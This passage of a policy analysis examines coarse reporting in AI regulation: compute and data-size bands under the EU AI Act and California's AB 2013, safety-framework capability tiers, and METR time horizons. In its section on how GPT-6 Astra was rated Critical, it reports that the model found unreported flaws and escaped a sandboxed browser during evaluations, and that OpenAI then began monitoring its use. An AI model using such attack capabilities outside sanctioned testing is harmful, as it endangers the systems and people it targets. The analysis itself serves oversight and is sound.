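This is 13% below the true figure, much closer than "10^25" alone would allow, but the reader was fairly lucky. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation between 20% and 60%, which would give 1.0×10^25 to 3.1×10^25. The estimate would double if the developer used 8-bit arithmetic, which is typically twice as fast, and roughly double again if the developer had counted only the electricity that went into the chips. A reader who knew none of these things would have to allow for anything from 1.0×10^25 to 1.2×10^26, even assuming H100s. This range is slightly wider than the order of magnitude the authority already has.

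So a reader can infer little from the energy figure without some knowledge of how the developer measured it. But national authorities can also ask for the entry describing the method. A developer that can't measure its energy use may estimate it from the computing resources, and an honest description of that calculation could include the chips used and what the total covers. Utilisation would then be the main unknown, leaving a range of compute estimates that spans a factor of three. In this example the bottom of the range is just above 10^25, so the authority could work out that the model is probably over the threshold even if the developer had rounded its compute figure.

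Reporting energy to one significant figure would barely help hide the compute, because "2×10^4" still means between 1.5×10^4 and 2.5×10^4. Hiding it would require giving the energy as a power of ten as well, which would be of little use to anyone studying how much electricity AI uses.

### Compute from the model's size

A national authority could also estimate compute as about 6 × parameters × tokens. For the same model, it would see "100–500 billion" parameters and "1×10^13" tokens, which could mean anything from 0.95×10^13 to 1.5×10^13. If the developer trained on the data once, the compute was between 5.7×10^24 and 4.5×10^25 FLOP, an eightfold range that includes the threshold.

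The rule can fail badly for mixture-of-experts models because the form has an entry only for the total number of parameters. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9×10^25 FLOP if the reader uses the total, which is nine times the threshold, but 4.5×10^24 if the reader uses only the active parameters, which is less than half the threshold.

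This is a problem for the AI Office too. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report compute calculated both from the model's size and from its hardware, so that officials can compare the two. The methods usually agree to within a factor of two. For a mixture-of-experts model, the AI Office can't calculate compute from the parameter entry, but it can from the chip-days. The form's example is 4×10^5 chip-days on A100s and 2×10^5 on H100s, which comes to 8×10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.4×10^25 at 50%. With this check, the AI Office would catch a developer that had under-reported tenfold, but it couldn't settle a case near the threshold unless it also asked for the utilisation.

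The last entry in the table probably gives away the most. Developers report the compute their model uses on a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, to two significant figures for national authorities as well as for the AI Office. Since a model needs about two operations per token for each parameter in use,

parameters in use ≈ compute for the task ÷ (2 × tokens generated).

The example model has 400 billion parameters and uses all of them, so it would need about 8.0×10^16 FLOP for the task. A national authority meant to see only "100–500 billion" can divide that figure by 200,000 and recover the parameter count to two digits. Combining the parameter count with the rounded token count puts the training compute between about 2.3×10^25 and 3.6×10^25 FLOP, so the upper bound is only 1.6 times the lower. Each entry is harmless by itself, but multiplication undoes the coarsening, much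 as addition did for the employment bands in County Business Patterns.

The method also works for mixture-of-experts models, because it gives the number of parameters in use. It is less accurate if the developer estimates the task's compute from running time instead of counting operations, or if the task involves very long texts, which need extra operations. It can't be used to estimate training compute if the developer measures the training data in documents or hours of video, as the form allows.

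National officials have to keep all of this confidential, so the danger is that a competitor could make these calculations after a leak or a hack. If national authorities get less detail in order to limit that damage, the form doesn't limit it very well, because anyone who obtained a national authority's copy could often estimate the training compute to within a factor of two or three.

### What outsiders already estimate

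A rival might gain little from stealing the coarse compute figure alone, because Epoch AI already estimates compute for many models. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation.

xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, is no longer at the frontier, but it shows what a rival can do with public information about a closed model. Erben and colleagues record that xAI's data center in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024, and that large training runs usually last two to four months. If xAI used the whole data center for one run of that length, at 30 to 50% of peak speed, the total was

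100,000 × 10^15 × (0.3 to 0.5) × (5.3 to 10.5 million seconds) = 1.6×10^26 to 5.3×10^26 FLOP.

This fits Epoch AI's estimate that Grok-3 passed 10^26. If xAI had dropped the digits and reported "10^26", a rival with this estimate would have learned nothing new. Rounding would have ruled out part of the rival's range, because "10^26" would have meant less than 3.2×10^26 and "10^27" would have meant more. A rounded "10^26" would also have left a regulator unsure whether the model was above 10^26. In this case, dropping the digits is better than rounding for both secrecy and regulation.

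The estimate depends on guesses about how xAI used its chips, and if those are wrong, the true figure could lie well outside the range. Epoch AI allows for this with its wider error margins. Even its best estimates span a factor of 9, so a band that spans a factor of 10 can narrow them only if one of the band's edges falls inside the estimated range. Its most speculative estimates span a factor of nearly 1,000, so knowing the order of magnitude would narrow them considerably. Coarse reporting therefore reveals the most about the most secretive developers, which may be one reason customers don't receive even the order of magnitude under the form.

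Rivals are more likely to see the parameter range because some of them are also customers, who build products on another company's models while developing their own. Confidentiality rules cover what they receive, but they will still know the range when they plan their own models.

A rival learns more from the range when a model is medium-sized than when it is very large. Suppose the rival guesses that a model has 90 billion parameters, give or take a factor of 3, or 30 to 270 billion. The range "50–100 billion" narrows that estimate from a factor of 9 to a factor of 2. If the rival guesses 2 trillion with the same uncertainty, "more than 1 trillion" narrows the estimate only to 1 to 6 trillion, a factor of 6. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rival couldn't work out what the model costs to run even from the exact total.

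## Training data sizes in ranges: the EU public summary and California's AB 2013

The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train each general-purpose model. Developers give data sizes in much wider bands in this summary than in the Model Documentation Form, where they disclose sizes only to authorities. California's AB 2013 also allows developers to publish the amount of data as a range, but lets them choose the range.

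### Fixed bands in Europe, free choice in California

The EU rule covers every general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-source ones. Developers fill in the template in the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, ticking one size band for each type of data.

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
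| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000, compared with 10 for a REACH tonnage band. Developers measure the data after cleaning it and may leave out datasets that keep changing.

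The Commission explains in the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* that it had to consider "the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". It describes the question about data size as a choice between "three very broad ranges", and doesn't ask how much data came from each source. It doesn't explain why it chose those boundaries for the ranges.

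AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems that Californians can use. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and the number of data points, which "may be in general ranges", according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. If one developer wrote "more than a billion" and another wrote "10 to 20 trillion", both could perhaps comply, but readers couldn't compare the sizes of their datasets.

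### Frontier models and a small model in one band

The EU's top band for text already includes most of the models people would want to compare. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares 11 entries from summaries published up to July 2026. Six models were in the top band, five in the middle and none in the lowest. The six were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark and two open models, Apertus-70B and SmolLM3-3B, which has only 3 billion parameters.

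The developers' own documents support this. The table draws on two summaries from OpenAI, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and on Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark. It also uses the SmolLM3 summary from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and summaries from Google and SpeakLeash, both titled *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). SpeakLeash's summary covers the Polish model Bielik. Google's band is the one Maynard recorded.

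| Model | Text band | Exact figure | Websites the developer crawled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Over 10 trillion | None | Kinds of site |
| GPT-6 Astra | Over 10 trillion | None | Kinds of site |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Over 10 trillion | None | Kinds of site |
| Muse Spark | Over 10 trillion | None | Link to a page about Meta's crawlers |
| SmolLM3-3B | Over 10 trillion | 11 trillion | None crawled; names public datasets |
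| Bielik v3 11B | 1 billion to 10 trillion | None | Kinds of site |

Training SmolLM3 took about 6 × 3 billion parameters × 11 trillion tokens = 2×10^23 FLOP. A 400-billion-parameter model trained on at least 10 trillion tokens would have needed at least 2.4×10^25 FLOP, or at least 120 times as much. The text band is therefore a poor guide to which models deserve scrutiny.

SmolLM3 is also only just in the top band. Hugging Face counted its 11 trillion tokens with a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) from one of Meta's Llama models. If another tokenizer had cut the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the total would have been 9.9 trillion, which is in the middle band. Bielik's place in the middle band is hard to interpret because SpeakLeash built it from an existing Mistral model, and a company that modifies someone else's model is supposed to report only the data it added.

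The bands also hide changes between generations. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on the EU market in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, and ticked the top band for text, images, audio and video both times. The data might have grown by 5% or tripled. OpenAI did report different web crawling periods, about 2018 to December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and about March 2013 to May 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. Google used a single summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes at least seven later models.

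Meta reported "more than 10 trillion" tokens for images and video together, and the same for audio, instead of using the template's units, which are numbers of images and hours. If Meta uses 25 tokens for each second of audio, its figure would mean over 110 million hours, which would reveal far more than ticking "over 1 million hours". But Meta also repeated the same description of the data for every type, so it may just have copied its entry for text.

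The middle band isn't much better at distinguishing models. Bria AI, which trains image models on licensed pictures, selected it and reported that its text data totaled at most 19.2 billion tokens. A model trained on 500 times as much text would be in the same band.

The top band, "over 10 trillion" tokens, protects secrets almost perfectly. Suppose a rival guesses that a model used 60 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of 3, so between 20 and 180 trillion. Learning that the model is in the top band would not narrow that range. A band of 30 to 100 trillion would narrow it from a factor of 9 to a factor of 3.3, so making the bands finer involves a trade-off.

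### How the EU emptied the top of its energy label

The EU has already had to fix a scale because most products had reached its top classes. Its energy label for household appliances started in the 1990s with classes from A to G. As appliances improved, lawmakers added A+ and A++ for fridges in 2003, and a 2010 directive allowed A+++. According to the Commission, about two-thirds of the fridges and washing machines sold in 2006 were in class A, and over 90% of those sold in 2017 were A+ or higher.

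In March 2021 the EU returned to an A to G scale on energy labels for fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions, and lamps followed that September. A fridge rated A+++ on the old scale could be rated C on the new one with no change in its electricity use.

Regulation (EU) 2017/1369, which introduced the change, also sets the conditions for repeating it. The Commission must review a label if it expects the technology to keep improving and estimates that 30% of the units sold are in class A, or 50% are in A and B. When it rescales a label, it should leave class A empty and aim for most models to take at least ten years to reach it.

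Experiments suggest that the extra plus signs weakened the label. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012), in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, found that energy efficiency mattered less to German consumers choosing between televisions if they saw the scale with plus signs than if they saw A to G. Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences for top-rated appliances*, found that German households valued a top-rated fridge more under the new scale, but that showing them the old and new labels together undermined this effect. Both studies measured stated choices, which may differ from what people do in a shop.

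Manufacturers also respond to where thresholds are set. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) found that American fridge makers designed many models to just meet the standard for Energy Star, a US efficiency label. AI developers have little reason to target the edges of the EU's data bands, since customers don't choose a model by the size of its training data and no legal duty depends on the band.

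Six of Maynard's 11 models, or 55%, were in the top text band within a year of the template's publication. That share would be well above the energy label's 30% trigger, although the label counts units sold and Maynard counted models. The template has no such trigger. The Commission has said only that it will review the template where necessary, in light of experience and changes in technology. OpenAI's September 2026 summary still used the original three bands.

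### When a new top band would fill

Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, expects growing pressure for finer bands or actual numbers, because the current scale can't tell a model trained on 12 trillion tokens from one trained on 50 trillion. If the Commission added a higher band today, the time until the first model reached it would be

years = log(lower edge of the band ÷ largest current dataset) ÷ log(yearly growth).

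The size and growth rate of the largest current dataset are not public, but both can be estimated. Heim and Koessler and Epoch AI, cited in the first section, put compute growth at 3x to 4x a year. If developers increase parameters and tokens in the same proportion, tokens grow by the square root of these figures, or about 1.7x to 2x a year.

The simple formula gave 3.8×10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Dividing that by 6 × 405 billion gives 15.6 trillion tokens, which was already above the template's highest cutoff a year before the Commission published the template. From that starting point, at the growth rates above, the largest text datasets would have reached about 60 to 80 trillion tokens by December 2026.

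| Lower edge of the new top band | Time to fill if tokens double yearly | Time to fill if tokens grow 1.7x yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 4 months | 11 months |
| 1,000 trillion | 3.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 10,000 trillion | 7.0 years | 9.3 years |

These are the times until the first model reaches the band, and most other models would take longer. To keep the band empty for ten years, the Commission would have to set its edge between 15,000 and 80,000 trillion tokens. That is probably more text than people have ever written, so developers could reach it only with large amounts of AI-generated text.

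Growth may well be slower than this. According to Maynard, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, which came out after the EU rule took effect, on approximately 15 trillion tokens of text and images, about as many as were used for Llama 3.1 405B. If other developers are also using their extra compute for things other than more data, a band starting at 100 trillion tokens could stay empty for years. Fixing a scale for a decade based on either forecast would be unwise.

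Adding bands when needed seems better than moving the old ones. The Commission could replace "over 10 trillion" with 10 to 30, 30 to 100 and over 100 trillion. Older answers would keep their meaning, whereas a shopper comparing fridges from 2020 and 2022 has to know that the energy-label grades changed in between. Whether finer bands are worth the loss of secrecy depends on what readers would do with them.

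### Copyright holders need sources more than sizes

The size of the dataset is nearly irrelevant to copyright holders, the people the summary is mainly meant to help. EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining unless the copyright holder has opted out. A newspaper that opted out in 2023 wants to know whether and when a developer crawled its site and whether the crawler respected the opt-out, none of which depends on whether the model was trained on 12 trillion tokens or 50 trillion.

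The size of the whole dataset might matter a little when the newspaper negotiates a fee. An archive of 3 billion tokens is 0.02% of a 15 trillion token dataset but 0.004% of an 80 trillion token one. However, that share is a poor measure of the archive's value, because a developer may train on good writing several times and on ordinary web pages once.

As the regulator, the AI Office can ask for the data size to two significant figures, so it doesn't depend on the public bands. Finer bands would most help researchers who want to know how much of a model's improvement came from more data.

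The EU template therefore requires more detail about sources. Developers must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of the same type. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed data, developers need only say whether they had agreements and what types of data these covered, because the copyright holders already know about their own contracts.

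The list of domains is also a form of coarse reporting, and it works badly for small sites. An illustrator's personal website is unlikely to be in the top 10%. The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the domain list as one of the main things copyright holders will get from the summary.

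So far, large developers haven't given copyright holders enough detail to check whether their work was used. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. A month later, OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra summary, which lists only kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources". It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which dated version OpenAI used, so copyright holders can't look up whether their pages were included.

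The template asks whether the developer has licensing agreements with copyright holders, and offers "yes" and "no". OpenAI also added a third box, "other", and ticked it, explaining that its broad partnerships may include access to private archives. Maynard had recorded the same answer for GPT-5.5 as a "yes".

Hugging Face, by contrast, named and linked to eight large datasets, so anyone can download them and search for their own work. SmolLM3 and GPT-6 Astra are in the same text band, but a copyright holder can do much more with SmolLM3's summary.

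Developers have some reason to keep their lists of websites secret, because a rival could use a good list to improve its own crawling. However, the Commission had already considered trade secrets when it decided to require the top 10%. A developer that omits the list is withholding information the template requires, whereas the template allows "over 10 trillion" as an answer.

### Grades for the summaries

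*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade the summaries by splitting the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gave its contact details. A summary gets 1, 0.5 or 0 on each check, and the more important checks count for more. The "transparency" score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The "usefulness" score combines accessibility and how easily the intended readers can understand the document.

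In January 2026 the researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They graded four other summaries and a similar Microsoft document that wasn't labeled as a public summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
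| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The scores reflect how well a developer completed the template, which isn't quite the same as how much it revealed. Bria scored well partly because it used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. One researcher did the scoring and another checked it, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that other people would give the same scores. Five documents are also too few to show much about the industry.

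The large developers have since published summaries, which got worse grades. By December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and graded 64. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Muse Spark a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. SmolLM3 got a B+ for both. The lab also listed 46 models that it thought should have a summary but couldn't find one for, and noted that the AI Office was investigating compliance.

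According to Maynard, 38 organizations representing creators and copyright holders have complained that the EU's rules don't give them enough information to exercise their rights. Better enforcement would address part of this complaint, because the rules already require the domain lists, but finer size bands would barely help.

### California's statements and xAI's lawsuit

The first statements under AB 2013 were also general. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that their data may include personal information, and that neither tried to verify the licensing status of specific content. PYMNTS expects other developers to take a similar approach, because the law allows estimates, ranges and general descriptions. Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic and its peers don't seem to be taking the law seriously.

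Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok learned from a particular drawing might at least get a dataset's name and collection dates. AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

xAI has challenged even these requirements, suing California's attorney general on December 29, 2025. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The First Amendment claim concerns free speech, because the law makes xAI publish statements about its data. xAI also argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, take its valuable data without compensation and leave developers unsure what they had to disclose, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI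 Training Data Sharing* (2026).

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused on March 4, 2026 to block the law while the case continues. The judge found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, partly because of its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

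xAI filed its opening brief in the Ninth Circuit on May 15, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). California replied that the law serves an important interest in giving the public information, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported. The court heard the appeal on November 18 and hadn't published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI.

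The trade secret claim looks weak for the amount of data. AB 2013 lets xAI choose a general range, and in July 2026 xAI disclosed in its public EU summary for Grok 4.5 that the model's text data came to more than 10 trillion tokens. The claim is more plausible for the names of datasets, because a rival could try to obtain the same ones. How much xAI would have to reveal about them depends on what counts as a "high-level summary".

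The complaint about vagueness is stronger for dataset sizes. The phrase "general ranges" in AB 2013 doesn't specify how wide a range California will accept. The EU avoids this problem by listing the ranges as checkboxes. California could do the same without asking xAI for more precision than it has already given in Europe.

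## Capability and risk tiers in safety frameworks and frontier AI laws

Lawmakers can set numerical bands for training compute and data because both are measured in units. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack has no natural unit, so developers describe levels of it in words and say which safeguards each level requires. They publish these tiers in safety frameworks, company policies for handling the most dangerous capabilities. METR lists twelve developers that have published such a framework.

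### Cyber tiers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical one creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI dropped its earlier "low" and "medium" tiers because they did not affect its decisions.

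Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. The framework has only one level for cyberattacks, "cyber uplift level 1".

| | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
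| Consequence | Tighter security, and safeguards against misuse before release | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Tighter security, and a written case before release that the remaining risk is acceptable |

These tiers are hard to compare because OpenAI defines them by what the model can do and Google DeepMind defines them by how much harm would follow. If software companies started fixing flaws faster, the same model might drop below Google DeepMind's level but still be rated High under OpenAI's framework. A regulator who hears that one company's model is High and another's has reached cyber uplift level 1 can't tell which model is more capable at hacking.

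The tiers for AI research have the same problem. OpenAI can rate a model Critical if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's lower level requires AI progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A threefold speed-up would fall short of OpenAI's threshold but would probably count as substantial under Google DeepMind's.

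Even within OpenAI, the wording of a tier is only loosely tied to an amount of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, uses a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Yet its top two cyber tiers, Tier 2 and Tier 3, have almost the same definitions as High and Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*. It also has a Tier 1 for weaker models, much like the levels OpenAI had dropped as useless.

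OpenAI has said it will push for compatible international ways of measuring capabilities. Until those exist, a tier is mainly useful to someone who has read the framework it comes from.

### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a tier. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper study, such as having outside experts try to draw out the dangerous ability. The group then makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides, so a score alone doesn't move a model to a higher tier.

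On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. By September 1, it had concluded that the model was Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While taking this version, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

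This is strong evidence of an unusual ability, but the definition refers to "many" systems and OpenAI described attacks on only a few. The company reached its conclusion by weighing all the evidence together, and outsiders can follow that reasoning but can't repeat it.

Under the framework, OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It had not specified any when it published the framework in April 2025, so it had to work them out when it already had such a model. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Before August, a regulator could have learned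 from the word "Critical" that OpenAI would have to take drastic action, but not what that action would be.

Nearly four weeks before the release, rivals also learned that OpenAI had a model that might be much better at cyberattacks than its last one. OpenAI chose to reveal this for the sake of openness, but a company more worried about its competitors might have waited.

### What "treated as High" means

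The evidence for Astra's tier was much weaker in biology. A model is rated High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Nobody can test this directly by asking novices to make weapons, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four written tests of laboratory knowledge.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
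|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten know-how | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may only mean that the model declined to answer. Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper limit on what the model knows. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions on the know-how test correctly, below the threshold of 48. Counting another 16 that it refused or only partly answered raised its score to 54. It would reach the threshold without this adjustment only if it knew the answers to at least 10 of those 16.

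Astra passed three of the four tests on this basis. OpenAI thinks two of those three may no longer separate good models from better ones, and is considering retiring them. As a precaution, it therefore treated Astra as High, and said that studies of people working in a real laboratory might change its mind.

A model that has reached High can give a novice meaningful help, but OpenAI may treat a model as High only because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. Both cases require the same safeguards, so the difference doesn't matter to a regulator checking them, but it matters a great deal to a health official who wants to know whether novices have become more dangerous. OpenAI blurs this distinction in the system card, writing in the summary that Astra "reaches" High in biology but in the detailed section only that it is treating the model as High.

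The card also gives OpenAI's scores to two decimal places, so OpenAI isn't using the tier to hide them. A rival can learn more from these scores than from the word "High". However, OpenAI's framework allows it to redact or summarize results to protect intellectual property or safety.

### When every new model is High

In December 2025, OpenAI said it would plan as though new models could reach its High level in cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg). It deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026. By the summer, a well-informed reader could learn almost nothing about the ability of OpenAI's latest flagship from its High rating, but could still learn which safeguards the company had to apply.

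The Critical tier let the scale distinguish between models again, but it works like an open top band, so a successor that could break into ten times as many systems would also be Critical. Google DeepMind's framework has had the same limitation from the start because it has only one cyber level. In some other areas, it adds lower "tracked" levels for models that might do significant but not severe harm. It also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level.

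Scores can show changes within a tier. Three of the tests OpenAI used to check whether Astra was Critical in biology also have results for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored about the same as Sol at predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package (0.528 against 0.529) and which animal cells some bat coronaviruses could enter (0.45 against 0.43). It did better than Sol at predicting how mutations change a human protein (0.40 against 0.30). All these scores were below OpenAI's thresholds, so the tier stayed the same.

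### What the EU, California and New York require

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies only to developers that sign it, and only to their models with systemic risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), it requires a developer to define "systemic risk tiers" in advance and use them to justify its decision that a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must also send the AI Office its full safety framework and, before release, a report on the model. It has to publish summaries of these only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

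The code lets developers word the tiers themselves, but for each risk it requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. This would prevent models from accumulating in the top tier unnoticed. Astra fits the definition of Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so that scale would need a Tier 4 to meet this requirement.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law allows thresholds with several tiers but doesn't define the tiers.

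A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An explained redaction is more useful to readers than an unexplained one because they can judge whether the missing information might change the conclusion.

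Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. Internal use may matter because it can begin before a model is sold. OpenAI, for example, worked with Astra for weeks before anyone could buy it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Companies can probably reuse much of the same paperwork. OpenAI already uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* both as its framework under SB 53 and as its public summary under the EU code.

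State rules like these face some federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' requirements would stay in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them.

Companies' voluntary promises to governments are narrower than these laws. Google DeepMind aims to share information with the authorities when a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This promise wouldn't require it to tell anyone that a model had reached that level if the company judged that its safeguards had dealt with the risk.

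### METR's 16-hour ceiling

A figure can also be coarse because nobody has measured it precisely. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it reported only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

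METR had run out of long tasks. According to METR (2026), its suite had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to over 20 hours, and none took more than 30. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. In simplified form,

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k),

where t is the task's length, H is the time horizon and k is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 70% of 10-hour tasks, and there is hardly anything longer to test it on. If k is 1, its time horizon is 23 hours. If k is 0.5, it is 54 hours. The data on long tasks can't settle which is right, so the answer depends heavily on how the model did on very easy ones. Oddly, a few careless mistakes on those can flatten the curve and make the measured horizon longer.

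The uncertainty was already large before Mythos Preview. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that METR, where Cotra works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans a factor of 12, more than a REACH tonnage band. "At least 16 hours" was therefore a sensible way to report a stronger model, but a regulator with a 24-hour threshold could not have used it to determine whether the model had crossed that threshold. The AI Office can ask for the exact figure behind "over 10 trillion tokens" of training data, whereas METR had no reliable exact figure for the time horizon.

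METR's November 2026 update raised the ceiling. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and concluded that these were also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, doubling the length of the longest task would give METR less than four months before it had to double it again. Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate, since METR normally pays human experts to do them.

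The update also included work that is hard to grade automatically. METR staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even a precise single time horizon would not show this gap between coding and judgment.

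### The UK institute's results by level

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has often published its results by difficulty level without naming the models. In its December 2025 trends report, the institute sorted cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. The leading models succeeded at about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience.

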